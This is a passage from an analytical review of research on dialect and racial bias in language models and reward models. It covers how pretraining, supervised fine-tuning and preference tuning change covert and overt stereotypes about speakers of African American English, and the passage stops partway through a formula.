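All these differences are statistically significant. T5 was an exception on death sentences, with 13.1% for AAE and 13.0% for SAE. The researchers left T5 out of the conviction test because its vocabulary lacks the two words.

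The tweets had nothing to do with any crime, and the models had no other evidence. Hofmann and colleagues chose this design to isolate the effect of dialect. It shows that dialect can change a decision when the model has no relevant evidence, but the evidence in a real case file might outweigh the effect. The researchers also did not report these tests for GPT-3, so the large gaps for GPT-3.5 cannot show what effect feedback training had on the decisions.

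To test for bias about employment, the researchers replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The models associated AAE least with jobs that require a degree, such as psychologist, professor and economist, and more with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. Across the models, occupations more strongly associated with AAE tended to have lower prestige, as measured in a 2012 survey of the American public.

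The evidence that dialect leads to less prestigious jobs comes from the older models and is weak for models with feedback training. Hofmann and colleagues write that the trend held for every model but was less pronounced for GPT-3.5. In their table, the slope for GPT-3.5 is −0.9 (p = 0.3), compared with −8.2 for GPT-2, so chance could easily explain the GPT-3.5 result. They could not run the test on GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface gave only the five most probable words.

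### Controls with other dialects and noisy text

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the models react badly to any unusual English, which would mean the result had little to do with stereotypes about Black people. They used an existing dataset of short story passages translated into AAE, Appalachian English and Indian English, with 226 pairs of SAE and dialect passages for each. The stereotype strength was 0.029 for AAE, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English. The Indian English figure was not significantly different from zero. Appalachian English shares features such as "ain't" with AAE, and Americans hold some similar stereotypes about its speakers.

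In a second control, the researchers corrupted the SAE tweets by changing each word at random with a probability of 25%. The corrupted tweets had a strength of 0.048, half the 0.097 for AAE, although they were much harder for the models to predict. An invented error, "he am going", did not evoke the stereotypes. The researchers then tested eight real features of AAE grammar one at a time, by comparing short phrases such as "she be drinking" and "she's usually drinking". All eight features had a positive average strength. This test also addresses the concern about faulty translations, because the phrases contain no slurs and differ only in the feature under test.

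A general bias against non-standard text could explain part of the effect, but the controls make it unlikely to explain all of it. Random errors produced an effect half as strong as AAE did, which Hofmann and colleagues attribute to the fact that dropping a word or letter at random sometimes produces an AAE form. In RoBERTa, Indian English scored 0.046, not far below the 0.053 for AAE.

The researchers ran these controls only on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, none of which was trained with human feedback. One related experiment on GPT-3.5 used software to insert AAE features into standard sentences. The strength was 0.072 with one feature per sentence and 0.174 with at least three. AAE grammar therefore affects GPT-3.5 too, but the experiment does not show whether another dialect would have had the same effect.

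### GPT-3 compared with GPT-3.5

To examine the effect of human feedback training, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 (davinci) with GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003). The five highest-scoring words were as follows.

| Model | Prompt names a Black person | Prompt quotes AAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |

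The averages over the nine prompts show the same contrast. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models did not really differ.

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt stereotype strength | 0.135 | −0.119 | below 0.05 |
| Overt favourability | 0.221 (−0.221 in the preprint) | 1.047 | below 0.001 |
| Covert stereotype strength | 0.153 | 0.187 | 0.3 |
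| Covert favourability | −1.146 | −1.029 | 0.6 |

GPT-3's overt favourability is −0.221 in the preprint but 0.221 in the *Nature* version, and the preprint is probably right. Both versions report a test statistic of −6.4, which fits the negative value, whereas the positive value would give about −4.2. A negative value also fits a list of adjectives that includes "aggressive" and "lazy". The overt improvement was therefore probably larger than the *Nature* figures indicate.

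Switching from SAE to AAE raised the probability of the 1933 stereotypes relative to other adjectives by about 17% in GPT-3 and about 21% in GPT-3.5. When the prompt named a race instead, this relative probability was about 14% higher for Black people in GPT-3 and about 11% lower in GPT-3.5.

### Whether covert prejudice got worse

In their abstract, Hofmann and colleagues write that current practices such as feedback training "exacerbate the discrepancy between covert and overt stereotypes". Covert strength exceeded overt strength by 0.018 in GPT-3 and by 0.306 in GPT-3.5. Of the 0.288 increase in this gap, 0.254 came from a fall in overt strength and 0.034 from a rise in covert strength that was not significant. Covert favourability rose slightly, so the gap in favourability widened only because overt favourability rose much more.

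The paper's discussion section states that larger models and models with feedback training "exhibit stronger covert, but weaker overt, prejudice". But the comparison with GPT-3 does not support the claim that feedback training strengthens covert prejudice, and the paper's own results section reports no clear effect on covert stereotypes. GPT-3.5 had the highest covert stereotype strength of the 11 model versions in the size comparison, but it was also the only one with feedback training and, at a listed 180 billion parameters, more than 60 times as large as the next biggest. Comparing it with the smaller models therefore cannot separate the effect of feedback training from that of size.

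As in the two-weight example, training can improve answers about named groups and leave the treatment of dialect unchanged. That is enough to explain the figures from Hofmann and colleagues, who also describe feedback as obscuring a racism that the models keep "on a deeper level". Their experiment does not show that GPT-3.5 learned to hide its treatment of dialect behind better answers about named groups.

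### What else changed between the two models

Hofmann and colleagues write that comparing these models let them examine feedback training "in isolation". The models' history contradicts this. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), text-davinci-003 descends from a different base model, code-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained on text and billions of lines of code. Microsoft Learn's *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?* repeats OpenAI's statement that the whole GPT-3.5 series was trained on a mix of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021.

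According to *GPT-Fathom* (2023), OpenAI applied supervised fine-tuning to code-davinci-002 to make text-davinci-002, and then reinforcement learning with PPO to make text-davinci-003. The new base model, code-davinci-002, already outperformed the GPT-3 series in every category of ability that *GPT-Fathom* tested. The comparison between davinci and text-davinci-003 therefore reflects both a change of base model and two stages of later training.

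The comparison with GPT-3 could mislead in either direction. If code-davinci-002 had a covert strength of 0.25, later training would have reduced it by a quarter, to 0.187, and the comparison would hide that improvement. If code-davinci-002 started at 0.10, later training would have nearly doubled the prejudice. The overt results are uncertain for the same reason, since the new base model may already have been more favourable towards Black people than GPT-3.

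This concern is realistic because some models trained without human feedback resemble GPT-3.5, which had an overt strength of −0.119 and a covert strength of 0.187. The larger RoBERTa had −0.090 and 0.166, and the largest T5 had −0.091 and 0.113. Pretraining alone can evidently produce low overt and high covert bias, perhaps through the choice or filtering of text.

Training may also have changed the size of the scores by making the model more certain. Lowering a model's temperature to *T* divides the differences between its log-probabilities by *T*, which for paired tweets multiplies stereotype strength by 1/*T* without changing the model's ranking of the words. In their gender test, Bai and colleagues had found that Anthropic's large trained models behaved much like the original model at a lower temperature. If the same happened here, a temperature of 0.82 would be enough to raise the score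 from 0.153 to 0.187. Greater certainty could also have hidden a real reduction in prejudice. This effect is only a possibility for GPT-3.5, and it would not explain the overt results, where the sign changed.

Comparing code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 would be cleaner, because it would separate the base model from each later training stage. Outside researchers could use all three in 2023, when *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* tested them through OpenAI's public interface.

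### How much nine prompts can establish

Each average in the feedback comparison comes from nine prompts. A p-value of 0.3 means the test did not detect a change, which is weak evidence that none occurred. The reported means and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.10 for the change in covert strength, so it could have fallen slightly, stayed the same or risen by more than half. For covert favourability, the interval is about −0.34 to 0.58.

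These intervals do rule out the disappearance of the covert prejudice. Eliminating the stereotypes would have required their strength to fall by 0.153, and reaching neutral favourability would have required a rise of 1.146, both far outside the intervals. The results are therefore better evidence that GPT-3.5 had much the same covert prejudice as GPT-3 than that feedback had no effect on it.

Even so, the intervals are probably too narrow. They reflect only how much the result varies with the wording of the prompt, and several prompts are nearly identical, differing in "he", "she" or "they". The test has only one model on each side, so it cannot show how much two training runs would differ by chance. On the other hand, Hofmann and colleagues treated the two sets of nine results as independent, although both models received the same prompts. Comparing the models prompt by prompt might have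 detected a smaller change.

The results also depend on the choice of tweets, especially in GPT-3.5. The adjective scores from the paired and unpaired tweets had a correlation of 0.83 in GPT-2 and RoBERTa, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but only 0.19 in GPT-3.5. Hofmann and colleagues trace the low correlation to words such as "musical" and "artistic", which GPT-3.5 associated with AAE in the paired tweets but not in the unpaired ones. The feedback comparison averages over both sets, so it doesn't show this disagreement in GPT-3.5, the model trained with human feedback.

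### Missing examples as an explanation

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the prejudice comes from pretraining. Text from the web contains negative portrayals of AAE, including parodies known as "mock ebonics". The web is also full of overt racism, but developers recognise that and remove much of it through data filtering and feedback. Covert racism passes through both because few people recognise it. The *Nature* version adds that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would train a model to treat speakers of AAE and SAE equally.

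The claim fits the scarcity of AAE in the public preference datasets the researchers cite, including Anthropic's. It is harder to confirm for GPT-3.5 because OpenAI has not released the comparisons it used. Even if those comparisons contained no AAE, that would not prove that its absence caused the result. Raters might have missed the prejudice even with suitable examples, or the new base model might have been more prejudiced to begin with.

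A direct test would start from a single base model and train four copies of it on:

- ordinary preference data;
- the same data plus prompts in AAE whose two answers treat the writer equally well;
- the same data plus pairs in which the chosen answer treats an AAE writer as it would an SAE writer, and the rejected answer does not;
- the same data plus an equal number of comparisons on an unrelated subject.

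Researchers would then repeat the probes on all four copies and the base model, using tweets and adjectives not in the training data. If Hofmann and colleagues are right, covert prejudice should fall clearly only in the third copy. A fall in the first would mean that ordinary feedback transfers to dialect. If the third copy did not improve, a lack of examples could not be the only obstacle.

Kondapally and colleagues found dialect bias in newer models too, then ran a partial version of this test. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to give each AAE tweet the same trait scores it had given the SAE version. This reduced the bias on several traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but not consistently when it was given both versions side by side. Examples of equal treatment can therefore change covert bias to some extent. The training used target scores instead of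 preferences between answers, so raters' comparisons might not have the same effect.

With open models, researchers can test the same model before and after feedback training, which removes the largest flaw in the original comparison. *Aligning to What?* (2025) does this using Hofmann and colleagues' probes.

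## What open models show at each stage of training

Several developers of open models publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. When a developer releases one after every stage, researchers can give them all the same test and see after which stage the result changes.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, releases unusually full sets for its OLMo models. OLMo chat models go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct, rather than from raters.

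Sharing a base model matters because bias scores vary by chance between pretraining runs. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten copies of a small open model, Pythia 410M, that differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of their training data. On the race items of CrowS-Pairs, one of the tests OpenAI used on InstructGPT, the share of pairs in which a copy favoured the stereotype ranged from 45% to 52%. Two separately pretrained models can therefore differ by several points for reasons unrelated to feedback.

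Researchers still have to check that the checkpoints belong together. Yahia and colleagues found that the official base version of OLMo 2 1B is probably not the model that the institute turned into the official chat version. The two models' parameters have a cosine similarity near 0, while another checkpoint in the same collection has a similarity of 0.995 to the chat version, out of a maximum of 1. Anyone comparing the two official releases would unknowingly be comparing models with different bases, which was also the main flaw in the test of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

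Each stage also changes both the training method and the data. If bias rises at DPO, the checkpoints alone cannot show whether DPO itself or the developer's choice of comparisons caused the rise.

### Stereotypes form early in pretraining

Yahia and colleagues ran bias tests on more than 780 checkpoints, mostly from the OLMo 2 and Pythia families. Their CrowS-Pairs bias score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher length-adjusted probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

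OLMo 2 1B scored 46% before any training and 58% after 130,000 steps, about 7% of the way through pretraining. It ended pretraining at 60% and stayed between 59% and 60% through post-training (SFT, DPO and RLVR). The early rise came as the model was learning to predict ordinary text, and Yahia and colleagues suggest that it learned stereotypes in the same way, from words that often occur together. To check this, they counted how often words for a group appeared near stereotyped and opposite terms in samples of the pretraining text. Where the text leaned more strongly towards the stereotype, the model tended to do so too, and this correlation lasted through post-training.

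The overall score is steady, but it combines changes in opposite directions. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which OLMo 2 1B favoured the stereotype, starting from the checkpoint that best matches the chat model.

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Before post-training | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race or colour | 508 | 60.0% | 56.7% | 56.3% | 56.3% |
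| Gender | 320 | 62.2% | 64.7% | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| Nationality | 216 | 53.2% | 56.5% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Sexual orientation | 93 | 48.4% | 40.9% | 41.9% | 40.9% |
| All ten types | 1,677 | 59.7% | 59.1% | 59.9% | 59.7% |

Over all of post-training, the total fell by one pair. The count fell by 19 pairs for race and 7 for sexual orientation, but rose by 21 for gender and nationality combined. Most of the change in each of these four types came during SFT. The changes are small, and some may come from pairs whose two sentences were almost equally probable to begin with. They also follow no common pattern across models. On StereoSet, a similar test, the average preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14% in OLMo 2 1B and 10% in Qwen2.5 1.5B but shrank by 9% in Llama 3.2 1B, though the uncertainty range for the Llama result includes zero change.

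Yahia and colleagues also used activation patching on these three models. A network computes a set of numbers, called activations, for each word at each layer, and patching replaces some of them to test what they contribute. The researchers added random noise to the word for the group, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype. They then restored the original activations one position at a time and measured how much of the preference returned. Activations copied from the base model into the chat model restored about as much of it as the chat model's own. Post-training had therefore left this part of the model's computation largely unchanged.

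These tests measure the probability a model assigns to a sentence outside any conversation. A chatbot could decline to repeat a stereotype to a user and still assign it a high probability here. Yahia and colleagues also tried BBQ, a multiple-choice test with generated answers, but the smaller OLMo 2 models favoured particular answer letters regardless of the question, which pushed their bias scores towards zero. A CrowS-Pairs score that stays flat through post-training is therefore good evidence that the probabilities a model assigns to ordinary text haven't changed, but only weak evidence about how it responds to users.

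The results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. The models' developers did not design their post-training to correct the stereotypes in CrowS-Pairs, so the stable scores do not show that suitable post-training would fail. Changing the pretraining data did not reliably reduce bias either. Across 25 models with different data mixtures, overall scores ranged from 52% to 60%. Removing Reddit from one mixture brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions.

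### What supervised fine-tuning changes

The changes are larger when researchers ask a model to perform a task. Ryan and colleagues used transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and the other guesses it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. The researchers kept only games that ended in a correct guess, cut each transcript just before that guess, and asked the model for the word.

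The base versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B had accuracies of about 5% and 8%, with a gap of about 1 percentage point between dialects. After alignment, the gap was up to 17.1 points. Accuracy rose for all three dialects but rose most for American English, and most of the difference appeared during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The table shows how much accuracy rose in two models that other developers made by applying SFT to Mistral.

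| Model after SFT | American | Nigerian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 points | +20.3 points | +15.2 points |
| OpenChat 3.5 | +36.3 points | +27.9 points | +20.3 points |

Preference tuning added little to the effects of SFT. Using DPO to turn Mistral SFT into Zephyr gave a further significant gain for American English, while the reinforcement learning that turned OpenChat into Starling made no significant difference for any group. Zephyr and Starling were both tuned on feedback from GPT-4. Llama 2 Chat is the only one of these models tuned on human feedback, and Meta has not released the version between SFT and preference tuning. The finding that SFT caused most of the damage therefore rests on models whose preference data came from another model.

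A parallel test on nine languages suggests why SFT matters so much. Ryan and colleagues found that 13.1% of the SFT data for Tülu 2, supposedly an English model, was in other languages, and the model improved in most of the languages they tested. Bengali, with 71 examples in more than a million, was an exception. When asked to find answers in a passage, all four chat models did worse in Bengali than their base models. This fits the idea that gains depend on how well the SFT data covers a language, although they did not retrain a model with more Bengali to confirm it.

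SFT also determines much of the stance a model's answers take on contested subjects. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and saved checkpoints during training. They asked each checkpoint 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the rise in the first 9% of training steps. Training it on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, barely changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points.

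The composition of the training data does not always predict which way a model will change. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked four checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B for stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying the workers' gender. A classifier then judged whether each story was about a man or a woman. The odds that a story was about a woman were 2.31 times as high after SFT as in the base model, 2.77 times as high after DPO and 3.14 times as high after RLVR. If the base model wrote about women half the time, these ratios would raise the share to 70%, 73% and 76%. Yet the SFT data contained only 7.7% more female words than male words, and it associated most of the 15 occupations with men.

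Gadhia and colleagues report that the share of women rose across occupations, but the base model's stereotyped associations between particular jobs and genders persisted. When the prompt did state the worker's gender, SFT made stories about men much more varied in content and stories about women only slightly more varied. After DPO, stories about women were no longer significantly more varied than the base model's. Counting only the number of men and women in the stories would not reveal this difference in variety.

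### When preference tuning changes a model

Bhatia and colleagues applied three kinds of preference tuning after SFT and found that all three usually changed a model's stances only slightly. Some shifts were larger. On climate change, reinforcement learning with PPO raised the share of supportive answers by 20 points, while DPO raised it by 1. The researchers give a plausible reason why most shifts were small, which is that the chosen and rejected answers in standard preference datasets take nearly the same stance. When they built a dataset whose paired answers clearly disagreed, preference tuning changed the model's stances.

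This is the same effect as in the two-weight example, but in real models. A flat line at the preference stage therefore does not prove that the method is weak, because the preference data may have contained nothing for the model to learn.

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found a similar contrast between two versions of OLMo. The prompt is an unfinished user message saying that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks the user requests, one harmless and one harmful. The message stops just before the result, and Nguyen records the probabilities the model assigns to "heads" and "tails". A neutral predictor should assign them equal probabilities. Each pair of tasks appears in four versions that swap the order of the tasks and the sides of the coin, so a bias toward the word "heads" cancels out.

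Most base models put the coin near 50–50, whereas many chat models gave the harmless task a higher probability. In Qwen 2.5 14B, that probability was about 83%. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, an ordinary chat model, the preference was absent after SFT and appeared at DPO. In OLMo 3 32B Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, the preference did not appear at any stage, although it also went through DPO. The DPO data for Instruct compare chat answers, while those for Think compare the work of a strong and a weak reasoner on reasoning tasks. Nguyen infers that the preference comes from ranking how an assistant behaves, and that DPO on other material does not produce it. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the two versions may differ in other ways. A cleaner test would change only the preference data.

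Nguyen's result also shows that preference tuning can change behaviour far from what it trains directly. It adjusts only what the assistant writes, yet it changed what the model expected a user to write. Fine-tuning on narrow material had a similarly broad effect. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct slightly favoured the harmless task, but it favoured the harmful one after further training on reckless advice about extreme sports or finance. That training data contained no coin flips, and the user requests in it were all ordinary. However, the harmful tasks are easy to recognise as harmful from their wording. This kind of transfer may not extend to covert bias, such as a condescending assessment of someone who writes in AAE, because the wording makes the harm less obvious.

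Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured transfer to missing topics more directly. They took survey questions that two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answered differently. They trained three base models on some of these questions, varying the share of examples that gave one group's answer from 0% to 100%. They then tested the models on the training questions, in their original wording, and on questions left out of training.

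On questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance in their data when they answered directly, but did so less when they reasoned first. Their answers to uncovered questions shifted in the same direction, but less far, and the effect levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the examples. Conditions favoured this transfer, because the uncovered questions came from the same surveys, had the same multiple-choice format and divided the same two groups.

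Liu and colleagues also tried to undo a model's acquired preference. A second round of SFT on balanced data brought the model back to roughly equal agreement with both groups, but DPO on balanced data changed it little. This fits the formula for the trained model, because evenly split comparisons give the two answers equal reward. To restore the balance, the data had to favour the opposing group by a clear majority. By the same logic, a developer could not remove a prejudice with comparisons that favour the prejudiced and the fair answer equally often.

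Smaller models trained on a larger model's answers to maths and general knowledge questions picked up some of its political leaning, which makes it harder to infer a model's biases from the topics in its training data. Scores on standard tests of social bias did not consistently change with political and religious preferences, so a shift in one does not imply a shift in the other.

Transfer can also fail, as Ryan and colleagues found with Starling's reward model. They gave it 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, with each of 181 countries in turn as the answer. For the countries in a 2023 Gallup poll, its ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the views of American adults. But the ranking did not carry over to Starling, the language model trained to score well on this reward model. Starling's preferences among countries stayed close to those of other models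 built on Mistral.

Ryan and colleagues conclude that a reward model has little influence on subjects that don't come up during preference tuning. Real training uses only some prompts and relies on transfer for the rest, whereas the formula for the ideal model applies the reward to every possible prompt. Here the lack of transfer was fortunate, because it kept the reward model's view of the world out of the chatbot, but it would be just as likely to block a good influence. A reward model that scored AAE speakers fairly might not help them if no training prompt concerned them.

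### Word associations in Llama 3

Llama 3 is the clearest case of overt and indirect bias moving in opposite directions within one model. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of the 70-billion-parameter model on stereotypes of Black people as bad, guilty or armed. The overt test measured how far the model agreed that "black" was related to a word such as "revolver" and "white" to one such as "wallet". In the indirect test, the model matched the words itself. The two kinds of prompt were similar in length and wording.

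Biased answers to the overt questions fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% in the chat model. Biased answers in the matching task, where 50% would mean no bias, rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. The comparison has no checkpoint between the two models, so it cannot show whether SFT or preference tuning caused these changes.

Sun and colleagues propose that the chat model's safeguards act only when the model represents race internally, and that alignment made it less likely to do so when the wording is ambiguous. To test this they used activation patching on the 8-billion-parameter version:

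1. They ran the matching task and stored the activations for "black" and "white".
2. They gave the model a question about whether a masked word referred to race or colour.
3. They replaced the activations of the masked word with the stored ones and measured how the probabilities of "race" and "color" changed.

Their score is the change for "color" minus the change for "race", so a positive value means the model treats the word more as a colour. In the chat model, the score was 0.188 for the matching task and 0.189 for prompts that explicitly described the words as colours. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white", the score was −0.345. In the base model, all three values were close to zero, which suggests that it kept both meanings available.

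A steering experiment tested whether this difference causes the bias. The researchers took the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them while the model did the matching task. Biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, removing a little over half of the excess above 50%. Inserting the activations in the earlier layers worked best. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treated the ambiguous words as racial terms lowered the figure more, to 42.4%. So making the model attend to race reduced the bias, whereas many older methods try to remove information about race.

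However, "black" in these prompts may simply mean the colour. English links black with guilt and misfortune in many expressions that are not about people, and revolvers are often black. When the prompt said that the words were colours, the chat model gave the "biased" answer 93.6% of the time, about as often as without the explanation. When the prompts used names, which refer to people, the figure was 38.5%, below the 50% that would indicate no bias. The rise from 64.1% to 91.4% may therefore reflect a change in how the model interprets an ambiguous word, with no change in its bias against Black people.

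Sun and colleagues reply that an association counts as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. That is a defensible standard for text that people read, but it measures something different from prejudice that affects decisions about a person. The steering result does not settle which interpretation is right, because a model that switches from the colour to the racial meaning should give fewer such answers under both. The names are closer to a test of covert bias, since they imply race without stating it, and the safeguards seem to have worked there. Dialect is a different kind of cue, because AAE has no second, innocent meaning for a model to fall back on.

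The patching and steering experiments also cannot show that the proposed mechanism explains the contrast in the larger model, because Sun and colleagues ran them on the 8-billion-parameter chat model. That model gave biased answers to 61.1% of the overt questions, compared with 8.1% for the larger one, so it evidently lacked reliable safeguards even when the question was explicit. The experiments do show that the smaller model's interpretation of "black" affects its answers.

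### Base models that cannot do the task

These studies probably disagree partly because base models follow instructions badly. A model that guesses only 8% of the secret words cannot show a 17-point gap between dialects, however poorly it understands one of them. A model that answers erratically will score near 50% on a two-way choice. Such answers could partly explain the base Llama's scores of 49.6% on the overt questions and 64.1% on the matching task.

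Training a model to answer consistently can expose a leaning it already had. Sun and colleagues always took the model's most probable answer. Under that rule, a model that favours the biased pairing by 55% to 45% in every prompt gives the biased answer every time, while a less consistent model may easily change its answer when the options are reordered. Gadhia and colleagues had a related problem because they had to give the base model a different prompt from the one they used after SFT. Their largest change, from base to SFT, therefore mixes the effects of training and wording. The later increases don't have this problem.

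Yahia and colleagues used sentence pairs, which don't require a model to follow instructions, so scores from before and after post-training are easier to compare. Those scores barely changed overall, which favours the view that post-training often reveals associations from pretraining. But post-training can also create new ones. Nguyen used the same plain-text prompt at every stage, and the preference for harmless tasks was still missing after SFT, even though the model could already hold a conversation. Whether post-training reveals or creates an association may matter little to users, because a dialect gap that was invisible in a base model affects them once the model is good enough to rely on.

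Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing the base model several worked examples before each question, so that it can do the task without further training. If the dialect gap or the word associations were then as large as they are after post-training, post-training would only have revealed them. Matched guise probing avoids much of the problem because it measures the probabilities of single words, which a base model can provide as easily as a chat model.

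## Whether the reward models themselves favour standard English

In RLHF, a language model learns from a reward model's scores, not directly from raters' choices. If the reward model scores Standard American English (SAE) above African American English (AAE), reinforcement learning meant to correct bias instead teaches the language model to prefer SAE, even if the raters were fair.

The harm depends on the kind of error. If a reward model often scores the worse of two answers higher when the text is in AAE, a language model trained with it would learn to give AAE speakers worse answers. If it scores an SAE answer above an AAE answer with the same content, the language model would learn to avoid the dialect. A reward model might also give an identical answer a lower score when the question is in AAE, but in theory this does no harm, because training depends only on the difference between the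 scores of answers to the same prompt. Taking half a point off every answer to a prompt would leave the trained model the same.

### Accuracy on answers translated into AAE

Mire and colleagues tested 17 open reward models with 2 to 20 billion parameters. Five were DPO models, which can also be used as reward models because DPO training implicitly defines a score for every answer.

The test items came from RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each have a chosen and a rejected answer. People made some of the choices, and others were made by assuming that a strong model's answer is better than a weak one's. The researchers removed items with computer code, which translation would have broken, and kept 1,843. Software then rewrote each prompt and both answers in AAE, using ten grammar rules and ten spelling rules that imitate pronunciation.

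A reward model is correct on an item if it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, so guessing would give 50%. On the SAE originals, accuracy ranged from 70% to 89%. All 17 reward models did worse on the AAE versions, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. The most accurate one, InternLM2 20B, fell from 89% to 85%, so it made about a third more errors.

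One published example uses a question about a partner's iPhone PIN. When all the text was in SAE, a DPO model called Matter 0.1 7B scored a refusal above the answer "1234", but in the AAE version it scored "1234" higher. Mire and colleagues describe this as leaking private information, but a reward model only scores the answers it receives, and "1234" can only be a guess. This reward model is also not typical, since its overall accuracy fell by only 1 point, which was not significant.

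The translation of the answers may explain the switch better than the dialect of the question. The software rewrote the refusal heavily, with phrases such as "deh owner of deh device", and left "1234" as it was. The reward model may have scored the refusal lower because of those changes. In two other examples, about blood test results and a sick dog, the question was the same in both versions, so the changes to the answers must have caused the switch. Translating only the prompt would be closer to ordinary use, where someone who writes to a chatbot in AAE usually gets a reply in SAE.

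The quality of the translations matters for the same reason. Three AAE speakers judged each grammar rule at least 91.4% accurate. AAE-speaking linguistics students gave the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. In the published examples, "types" became "tops" and "lines" became "lans". A dialect classifier gave the translated texts an average AAE probability of 0.10 to 0.15, compared with 0.39 for texts people had written in AAE and 0.19 for SAE rewrites of those texts. The classifier was trained on tweets, so it may work poorly on chatbot answers, but its results add to the doubt about how well the translations represent the dialect.

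Any odd spelling might lower accuracy somewhat. Yang compared the effects of AAE and other text changes on language models solving reasoning problems. Putting the problems in AAE lowered accuracy by 3.09 points, while random changes to characters and translation into other languages lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.23 points. AAE therefore seems to reduce accuracy more than noise does, although Yang tested models that answer questions, not models that score answers.

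### Scores for SAE and AAE versions of the same text

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of matching SAE and AAE texts. They used the benchmark items and 2,365 human-written pairs. Hofmann and colleagues had used 2,019 of these pairs, which were tweets and their translations, and the other 346 came from online sources and transcribed speech. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, which divides the average gap in score by a measure of how much the values vary. A positive *d* means that the SAE texts scored higher on average.

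| Comparison | Texts | Range of effect sizes | Reward models scoring SAE higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE text and its AAE version | Translated by rule | 0.44 to 1.03 | 17 of 17 |
| SAE text and its AAE version | Written by people | −0.65 to 0.34 | 6 of 17 |
| SAE and AAE answers to an AAE prompt | Translated by rule | 0.34 to 0.85 | 17 of 17 |
| SAE and AAE answers to an SAE prompt | Translated by rule | 0.39 to 0.96 | 17 of 17 |

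All the reward models showed a fairly large preference for SAE on the translated texts, but this preference mostly disappeared on the human-written ones. There, 10 of the 17 effects were smaller than 0.2 in either direction, and 11 favoured AAE. The three strongest preferences for AAE all came from DPO models.

The results show that reward models penalise AAE produced by translation software, but it is uncertain whether they penalise the dialect as people write it. The human-written pairs are mostly tweets with no question attached, so the researchers had to give the reward models an empty prompt, a format unlike their training data. Mire and colleagues therefore put more weight on the benchmark items. But the benchmark translations contain respellings that a fair-minded rater might also mark down in a chatbot's answer.

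Mire and colleagues also found weak evidence of a penalty when they checked whether reward models gave lower scores to texts that the classifier rated as more AAE-like. This was true of 11 of the 17 models on the benchmark texts and 9 on the human-written ones. No correlation was stronger than 0.4, and the texts differed in content, so their subjects could explain some of the correlations.

Comparing answers to the same prompt is the most relevant test for training, because reinforcement learning depends on the difference between their scores. None of the 17 reward models scored the AAE answer higher after an AAE prompt, as a model that encouraged a chatbot to match the user's dialect would. The average effect in favour of SAE was 0.57 after an AAE prompt and 0.62 after an SAE prompt, so the user's dialect made little difference. Mire and colleagues conclude that reward models steer conversations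 towards SAE.

Whether this steering harms AAE speakers depends partly on what they want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated an AAE chatbot as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than an SAE one, and interviews in which speakers said they were frustrated at having to switch to SAE to get good results. A chatbot that answers in SAE may suit many of these users, as long as it understands and judges their AAE questions properly. The loss of accuracy is therefore the more serious finding if it also occurs when only the question is in AAE.

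### The same answer after a question in AAE

Yang changed only the question. The study covered ten reward models from three developers, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and used reasoning problems that exist in both SAE and AAE. Each reward model scored the correct answer twice, once after each version of the problem. For problem *i* with answer *y_i*, the gap is

$$\Delta r_i = r(x_i^{\text{SAE}}, y_i) - r(x_i^{\text{AAE}}, y_i)$$

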